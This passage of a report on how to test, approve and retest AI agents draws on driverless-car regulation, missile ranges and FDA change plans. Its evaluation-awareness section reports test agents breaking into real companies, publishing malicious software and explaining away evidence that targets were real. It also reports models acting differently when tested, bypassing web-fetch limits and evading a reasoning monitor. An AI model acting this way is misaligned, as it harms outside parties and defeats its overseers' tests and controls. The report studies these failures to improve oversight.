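The mileage requirement can't show that a car is safe. If a company drove 50,000 miles without a crash, the 3/n formula would still allow up to 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes over that distance, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND.

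Deaths are much harder to measure because human drivers cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate a similar death rate to within 20%. They concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release.

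Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, despite this research. The requirement makes more sense as a test of experience. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department chose 50,000 miles based on data from companies that already had permits, and that it won't rely on the distance alone.

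The best evidence about driverless cars came after deployment. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. By its own count, its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

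A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though Waymo chose the method of comparison. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

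### The freeway suspension

Despite good average results, Waymo's cars had a serious problem on freeways. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway service nationwide after its cars drove into closed construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving in late July.

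On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle.

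Waymo's injury figures and the DMV's decision are compatible. Most of Waymo's driving does not involve freeway construction, so even a high failure rate there would barely affect the average. Because the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, it would not appear in the injury figures. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page used human crash rates for surface streets as its comparison. If the June 2026 comparison did the same, it is weak evidence about freeways.

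The three cars on Route 101 also look like an example of correlated failure. Cars with similar software were probably more likely than human drivers to misjudge the closure in the same way, though three human drivers might also have followed one another into it.

One advantage of the limited envelope was that the DMV could remove freeways without stopping Waymo's service on other streets in California. Regulators had also expanded the envelope gradually. Before November 2025, Waymo's permitted area in northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

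But the envelope did not prevent the failures. It included closed freeway lanes, and the evidence Waymo relied on to resume in July did not show that its cars would enter another closed lane about three months later. Narrowing a system's job makes rare situations fewer and easier to list, but some always remain.

An AI agent's operating limits would be harder to define and enforce than a car's. A car can use a map to tell whether it is about to join a freeway. The California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) required manufacturers to certify that their cars could not drive themselves outside the areas they had disclosed. An agent told to "tidy up the shared folder" may have no comparable way to tell that one of the files is the only copy of a legal record. Agents also have no good equivalent of a mile, since one task might be renaming a file and the next moving a company's payroll.

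### Approving uses instead of models

A customer can get much of what a mission profile provides by approving an agent for one use at a time. The hospital did this when it approved an agent for routine updates. The hospital knew the tasks, could count how often each came up, and could copy the environment.

The approach also lets testers study the people who will work with the agent. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Pentagon research programme on air combat in which test pilots could override the AI. The pilots often took over too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A general test of the software's flying skill would not have revealed this.

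The drawback is that a developer with millions of customers can't examine every use, and a large company might have hundreds of its own to examine. Grouping similar uses would reduce the number of examinations, but each group would describe the agent's work less precisely.

People also tend to use an agent for more than it was approved to do. If a firm approves an agent to summarise contracts but leaves it connected to email, someone will eventually ask it to send an email. The agent therefore needs least-privilege permissions, meaning only those its approved use requires. Where the customer can limit permissions this way, approving specific uses seems clearly better than treating a model as safe for everything.

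### Testing real tasks and rare ones

Testers can draw test cases from records of real use, with private information removed, so they don't have to guess how common each kind of task is. They need to resample regularly because the mix of tasks may change, and the sample still won't include tasks that people haven't yet thought of.

A random sample is also inefficient for testing rare but dangerous tasks. If one task in 10,000 involves deleting customer records, a sample of 10,000 tasks would contain one such task on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

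It makes more sense to test deletions deliberately. If testers write 3,000 varied deletion tasks and the agent passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate for deletions is about 0.1%. Since only one task in 10,000 is a deletion, failed deletions should make up at most one in ten million tasks. Testers would need about 30 million randomly chosen tasks to establish the same limit.

This greatly reduces the testing needed, but it works only for dangers that someone has thought of. If one task in 1,000 is of a kind that nobody listed, and the agent always fails at that kind, its overall failure rate is at least 0.1% however well it does on everything else. Listing a danger also doesn't ensure that the agent will avoid it. Waymo had known about construction closures since at least May, and its cars still entered one in November.

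### Limiting the size of possible harm

When testers can't show that failures are rare enough, the operator can make each one less harmful. Suppose an agent that handles refunds can give a customer no more than $50. Even if it made 300 mistakes in a day, the company would lose at most $15,000, while without the limit a single mistake could cost more.

The limit should also apply to all copies of the agent combined. A cap of $50 per refund would not help much if every copy misread the same new policy and paid 100,000 customers a total of up to $5 million in an afternoon. A company-wide daily limit would keep that day's loss to a set amount, such as $20,000. The California DMV can similarly restrict a driverless car company's fleet size, and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

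Like runtime assurance on an uncrewed boat, limits on harm don't depend on predicting why the agent will fail. They work less well for harms that nobody can measure in advance. For example, an agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong person may already have done most of the damage. Limits can also make the agent useless, such as when a hospital needs to update 4,000 computers tonight and the agent is allowed to change only 20.

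### Arguing from a safety case

A safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Google DeepMind requires safety cases before it launches some models. The evidence can come from the system's design as well as from trials.

The hospital might claim that its agent won't put a ward computer out of action for more than ten minutes. It could support this by showing that the agent rarely breaks a computer, and that the backup software can restore one within ten minutes when it does. A thousand clean updates would limit the rate of breakages to about 0.3%. Three hundred clean restorations would limit the rate of failed restorations to about 1%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, they should occur together in at most 0.3% × 1% = 0.003% of updates. The hospital would have needed 100,000 clean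 updates to show this directly, and it got there with 1,300 trials. (Its confidence in the combined figure is a little lower, because either limit could be wrong.)

The weak point is the assumption of independence. A bad update might break both the computer and the backup software, and the true figure could then be as high as 0.3%. A good safety case states this assumption so that a reviewer can ask for restoration tests on computers damaged by a bad update.

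California now requires manufacturers of automated vehicles to submit a description of their safety case with their permit applications. The California DMV's 2025 proposal listed 14 subjects for it to cover, including the intended use, the operating envelope, testing, remote assistance and what happens after a crash. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV acknowledges that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. It asks manufacturers to explain how their evidence supports their argument, but not to submit all of the evidence, which could be long and technical.

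That leaves the DMV partly dependent on the manufacturer's account, although Sidley notes that the DMV may consult outside experts. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, could make this worse. Sidley says it would bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. A manufacturer can write a safety case for a dangerous car, so states need the power to reject bad safety cases.

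For general-purpose agents, a safety case is most convincing when it covers a narrow use and relies on limits that the agent can't change. "This agent can't edit payroll because its account has no access to payroll" is much easier to check than "this agent will behave sensibly whatever anyone asks". A developer that wants to sell an agent for any task has to defend something closer to the second claim, and no practical number of trials would be enough by itself to establish that.

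## Does a test still count if the agent recognises it or acts outside it?

An AI agent, unlike a missile, might behave differently because it is being tested. If it follows the rules more carefully when it recognises a test, a thousand clean trials are weaker evidence of its behaviour in deployment than they seem.

Conversely, several agents in 2026 knew they were in a test but did not accept that they had left it, and they broke into real companies' systems.

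### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The model might notice that a company has no customers, or that a server replies faster than any real one could. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

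The simplest measure is how often a model says, in its answer or written reasoning, that it suspects it is being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than earlier models.

A model's statement that it suspects a test is imperfect evidence that it behaved differently. An employee who wonders whether a strange email is a security drill may report it either way. A model can also act on a suspicion without writing it down, and what it writes can depend on who it expects to read it. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might be affecting anyone real, the model acknowledged that they might be in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

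Researchers can also use interpretability tools to turn some of a model's internal activity into words or scores. These may reveal that the model identified the situation as a possible test, even if its output never mentioned this.

### The results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

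For the system card, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the records of its automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

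These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that the system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection seems right, because the choice could be to leave a password file alone, which would make the model look safer than it is, or merely to write a longer explanation.

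Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version and found that, by a looser measure, in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

In the worst case, a test that the agent recognises provides no information about how it behaves in deployment. Testers who ran 1,000 independent trials without a failure would then have to discard every trial the agent recognised.

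| Share of trials recognised | Trials left | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |

The worst case is probably too gloomy, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes and see what happens to its behaviour. One way is to suppress the internal activity associated with being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.7, deception increased by more than it had in earlier models, so some of that model's good behaviour in tests apparently depended on recognising them. (Suppressing the activity may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning too.)

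More detailed experiments came out of an accident.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

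The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a made-up company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where to look.

The first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed a group of runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. A wider search of about 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

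| Model | What it did outside the test | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's private information | Took the system to be part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it |
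| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated parties' systems after its own target shut down | Decided the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |

When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the affected organisations. Neither had noticed anything.

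AISI had a similar incident in late July, except that it had deliberately given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had taken place over four days. The paper reports no known real-world harm.

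Other developers had the same problem. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been given false information, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

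By September Anthropic had decided that the models were also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

The change came partly from a comparison. Researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

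The researchers then went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software. They edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real or more obviously fake, and let the model continue many times. When the evidence suggested the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

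For Mythos 5, then, a large change in the stated belief made almost no difference to what it did. The internal research model was different. Left alone at the point where it had originally stopped its attack, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. When the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off every time, and with a statement that everything was simulated, it never did. (Putting words into a model's reasoning is a blunter method than showing it evidence, so the two results are not quite comparable.)

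Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company was genuine. Denying it permission had a larger effect. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

These experiments start from a few points in a few runs, and the records already contained bad behaviour that the model might simply continue. They still suggest that the effect of evaluation awareness varies too much between models to assume what it will be in any one of them.

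Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden evidence, coordinated with other agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But its tests before release had not detected the problem. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from very low to low.

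Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Evaluation awareness could therefore make this test too pessimistic, because a model might do things in a simulation that it would refuse to do to a real company.

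### The October disclosures

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

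Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes the tests safer but less like real work. For example, an agent can read a saved copy of a website, but it can't find out what happens when it submits a form there. The restriction on evaluations also doesn't cover staff using Claude for their own work, which led to some of the October cases.

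### How weapons ranges approve the trial itself

A missile test can kill people even if the missile never enters service, so the test needs its own approval, whatever the testers hope to learn from it.

Safety staff work out where the missile or its debris could land if it failed at any point in the flight. They clear ships and aircraft from that area and can refuse the launch. Many missiles under test carry a flight termination system, which lets a safety officer destroy a missile that leaves its planned corridor. The officer works for the range rather than the missile's developers, who may be reluctant to destroy an expensive prototype.

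Like a cap on refunds, these precautions work whatever the cause of the failure. That suits agents, because developers test them to find out what the agents can do. Agents are harder to contain than missiles in one respect. A missile runs out of fuel within minutes, while the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the agents could reach machines anywhere in the world.

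### A gate before the test

A developer therefore needs a deployment gate before a realistic test as well as after it. The first gate would approve a particular model, with its tools and connections, for a particular trial. Approval would require that the agent can't reach anything outside the test, or that staff can stop it before it does serious harm there. The hospital's isolated copy would need this gate too, because someone has to check that it has no link to the hospital.

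The 2026 incidents suggest what the approver should look for:

- Someone other than the test's builder has tried every route from the test environment to the internet. Anthropic thinks that careful checks of this kind would have helped to reveal the misconfiguration sooner.
- The instructions name the systems the agent may touch. This isn't enough alone. A reminder made Mythos 5 stop at once in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.
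- The agent has a working way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but the command didn't work. When researchers gave the internal research model a proper exit, it used it within four turns in every rerun from the point where it lost its target.
- Something other than the agent can end the run. Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026).

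The last safeguard should depend on what the agent does, not on its explanation. When Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the old records, one type that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

AISI has come closest to using such a gate. After its incident, it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. It was ready to resume most of its testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But AISI itself decided when its tests were safe enough, whereas a missile's developers need the range's permission.

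### Tests that are harder to recognise

Making tests more realistic, with believable data and tools that respond as real ones would, is the obvious remedy for evaluation awareness. But the Mythos 5 incident shows that realism has a drawback. If developers often put models in convincing copies of the internet, a convincing internet is no longer good evidence that the model has left the test. More realistic tests could therefore make an agent more likely to mistake a real company for a pretend one, so they need better isolation.

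A shadow trial avoids some of this because its inputs are real, but it suits single decisions better than long tasks. In a 500-step task, the agent needs to see the result of its first action before it can choose a second. Nobody carries out the actions in a shadow trial, so someone has to make up the results, and after a few steps the agent is back in a simulation that it may recognise.

Records of real use can reveal problems, as the October disclosures show, and they contain no test for the agent to recognise. But the agent must already have the authority to cause those problems, so the records come too late to inform the first decision to grant that authority. They suit a gate that expands authority in small steps. They are also hard to search, as Anthropic found when its first search missed an incident.

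Examining a model's internal activity could in principle reveal awareness that the model doesn't voice. Anthropic examined 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated, using a tool that describes the model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The model might have had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence. The company still has more confidence in what models write and how they answer questions, despite the faults of both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

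For now, the most useful evidence would probably come from running the same task twice, once with the model led to believe that it is in a test and once with it led to believe that it isn't. If an agent behaves equally well in both runs, it matters much less how often it recognises a test. Anthropic could make a rough start without new experiments, because it already scores its test records for evaluation awareness. It could publish the rate of bad behaviour separately for the 43% of records above the threshold and the 57% below it.

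## When must a changed model be tested again?

Suppose the hospital finishes its six stages in March and lets the agent update most of its computers. By June, the provider has released a new model, the IT staff have rewritten two of the agent's instructions, and the backup program has a new version. The agent still has the same name and login, but nobody has tested the new model, instructions, and backup program together.

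### What can change after approval

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method for testing agents after a change, counts an agent as a different one if its instructions, tools, model or controlling logic changes. An operator should also track changes to the agent's permissions, memory, users and environment, because any of these can make old test results misleading.

| What changes | Example at the hospital | Can the hospital see it if the model is a remote service? |
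|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider retrains the model | Only if the provider announces it |
| The provider's instructions and filters | A new filter blocks some commands | Usually not |
| The hospital's instructions | IT staff add a rule about laptops | Yes |
| Tools | The backup program gets a new version | Yes, unless the tool is also a remote service |
| Permissions | An administrator adds a ward | Yes, in the access records |
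| Memory | The agent saves a note that ward 6 is empty after midnight | Yes, if the hospital stores the notes |
| Users | New technicians join the night shift | Yes, but nobody may think of it as a change to the agent |
| Surroundings | The hospital buys a new type of scanner | Partly, since attackers don't announce new methods |

The hospital knows least about the model, which runs on the provider's computers. Some providers offer both a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed and a general name that always points to the newest version. The hospital should choose the dated version, though it still has to trust the provider not to change it.

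Bhardwaj gives a hypothetical example of an agent that sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department on Monday. The provider then updates the model without telling anyone, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. The company finds out when customers complain. If it had run the same 30 requests through the agent every night, it would have seen failures rise from about two to about nine. But a fixed nightly test wouldn't reveal that customers had started asking for different things.

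### Three rules for retesting

The simplest rule is to retest after every change. Nobody then has to judge which changes matter, but the rule is practical only if the tests are short. The hospital's shadow trial alone takes eight weeks, and an agent that saves a new note every night would need retesting every night.

Another rule is to retest after a material change, meaning one that could invalidate the approval. This saves a lot of work, but someone, possibly a developer who wants to release the new version, has to decide what is material before seeing any test results. Small changes can also have large effects. If someone changes an agent's instruction from "never restart a computer in clinical use" to "avoid restarting computers in clinical use", the agent may restart one.

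The third rule is to approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, though this covers only changes that somebody expected. The same approach was suggested earlier for weapons whose software needs retraining within hours.

An operator can combine the rules. The hospital could run a short automatic test after every change, repeat the longer stages after a material one, and agree in advance on which changes need only the short test.

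### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly uses the second rule. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and a new one after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

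For example, if an employer's screening program became much less accurate after retraining, the change would probably be substantial, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. If the provider adapted the program to choose which employees to dismiss, that would change the program's purpose, even if the model stayed the same.

Providers can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in their original technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. If regulators accepted a description as vague as "we will retrain the model as needed", providers could make almost any change without a new assessment.

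The rule does not apply in practice yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI safety components in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Many agents will never need a conformity assessment, because the Act does not class them as high-risk.

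### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

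FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
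- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. It can release the new version if, in testing, the software raises significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity (also called recall) falls by no more than a set margin.

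In another version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. Although nothing has become worse, the manufacturer needs new authorisation to market the device for this use, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions.

The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device rather than the previous version, so that small losses don't add up over successive updates. If each version only had to come within two points of the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

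The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the devices or seek a court order.

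Manufacturers have used these plans for real updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in each subgroup.

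Researchers found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their models much. Manufacturers generally lock a model once it is authorised, according to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing medical AI.

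The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and it remains final but non-binding. A similar document for all medical devices was still a draft in May 2026, although the agency had planned to finalise it that fiscal year.

The hospital could write a plan like this for its update agent, but it would have less control than a device manufacturer, which retrains its own model and can follow its own protocol. The hospital's provider makes the changes and has never agreed to the plan, so the plan works only if the hospital can stay on the old version until the new one has passed testing.

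New models also tend to have new abilities. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer can leave the predictions out of its marketing, but an agent may use a new ability whether or not anyone advertises it. A model that installs updates better but can also get around access controls should therefore count as a material change. The hospital's plan would need to test for new abilities as well as worse performance.

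### Why security authorisation is slow

In defence, a model can be out of date before it gets permission to run. Software on a Pentagon network needs an authority to operate, an official's decision that the security risk is acceptable. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update AI models every few weeks or months. A developer that released an update every six weeks would produce about nine to thirteen new versions in that time.

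In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported getting an authorisation in less than six months. One service is supposed to be able to accept another's review, but often still repeats the whole review.

Reviewers' workload is also growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks. If each supplier updated its model every six weeks, reviewers would have about 70 new versions a year to examine. The department also wants to deploy new models within 30 days of release.

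Continuous authorisation is meant to solve this problem. Reviewers approve the way a team builds, checks and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without a separate review of each one. If monitoring reveals a serious weakness, officials can withdraw the authorisation. Congress has written this approach into law.

It is also part of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's route for buying software that changes often. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the pathway's two phases. In the planning phase, a programme writes its strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the execution phase, the team repeatedly builds, tests and releases new versions and gets feedback from users.

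Lugo and Davis followed an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning phase. They found that the rules covered gradual delivery and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no guidance on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions, or what to do if its performance drifts. Each programme office has to decide these things itself, and offices may reach different answers.

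Lugo and Davis used documents collected in November 2025, and a newer Pentagon instruction fills part of the gap. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that, since 8 September 2026, Pentagon organisations have had to check that an AI system meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it against them in use. Teams that use AI to write or test software must also record which models and versions they used.

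The Pentagon's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* recommends automating tests as far as possible and sharing results among testers and with security certifiers. That could save months, as long as everyone checks which version the results came from.

### Why security approval is not enough

An authority to operate doesn't establish that a system does its job, and neither do the security tests of the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT. A model that mistakes half of all lorries for tanks could still receive an authority to operate.

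Kane and Chaudhry therefore suggest speeding up only the security approval. A frequently updated model would quickly get provisional security approval and then be monitored. Independent testers would separately compare its accuracy with that of human analysts, try to make it fail, and repeat the tests on each new version. A model would have no part in choosing targets until it had completed these tests.

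This division makes sense because software can monitor for unusual network traffic all day, while a model's mistakes about targets are much harder to notice, as with the truck recogniser.

### What a two-point drop means

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a changed system to check whether anything has gotten worse. Suppose the old version of the hospital's agent passes 196 of 200 test updates and the new version passes 192, so the pass rate falls from 98% to 96%.

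The new version had 8 of the 12 failures. If the two versions were equally reliable, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one. The new version would then have at least 8 of the 12 about 19% of the time, so the drop could easily be luck.

It could also be real. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one point better to about five points worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 98% to 96%, testers would need this many cases for each version:

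n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% cutoff and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A test that looks only for a decline, as Bhardwaj's does, needs about 900 cases. With 200 cases per version, even that test would detect a real two-point drop only about 30% of the time. The hospital's nightly test of 30 cases would take 38 nights to reach 1,140.

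Bhardwaj assumes that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. Testing both versions would take 2,280 runs, which would cost between $11,400 and $34,200 at that price. The 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's own experiments were simpler and cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each.

Testers can save money by stopping a test once the evidence is clear. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, a test that would normally need 109 runs needs about 52 on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has become much worse. Testers can also compare how the two versions work, such as which tools they use and how many steps they take. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this comparison detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while counting passes and failures detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily for the worse, so the comparison is better for deciding when to investigate than whether to approve.

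The testers should also look at which cases failed. If the new version failed the same four updates as the old one and four more, the two versions differ on only four cases, and the new one did worse on all of them. If neither version is better, the chance of that is 1 in 16 (about 6%), which is more worrying than 19%. The testers should rerun those four cases to check. If all four new failures were restarts of computers in clinical use, the hospital should reject the new version whatever the statistics.

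### What a gate should do with an inconclusive result

AgentAssay allows for three verdicts. Before the test, someone chooses the smallest drop in the pass rate that would matter.

| Verdict | When testers reach it | What happens at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The drop is statistically significant and large enough to matter | The new version is blocked |
| Pass | The drop is not significant, and the test was large enough to detect one that mattered | The new version goes ahead, if the tests covered enough of what the agent does |
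| Inconclusive | Neither set of conditions holds | A person reviews the case |

If a two-point drop matters to the hospital, its result is inconclusive, because 200 cases are too few to detect one reliably. If only a ten-point drop matters, the same result is a pass, because 200 cases would almost certainly reveal a drop that large. The hospital therefore has to choose the smallest drop that matters before it sees the results, or the IT staff could pick whichever threshold gives the verdict they want.

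Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person because some teams may reasonably accept the uncertainty. This is sensible for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but for an agent with more authority, the reviewer should normally keep the old version and order more tests. Otherwise, a team could get its updates through by testing too little. With 20 cases per version, a two-point drop would almost never produce a fail, and a busy reviewer might get used to approving inconclusive results.

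The reviewer could also let the new version run with less authority. The hospital might return it to the supervised stage on 40 office computers, where it would do useful work while the testers collected more results. This might be the best option if the new version fixes a serious security flaw in the old one, because keeping the old one could be the greater risk.

### Rolling back

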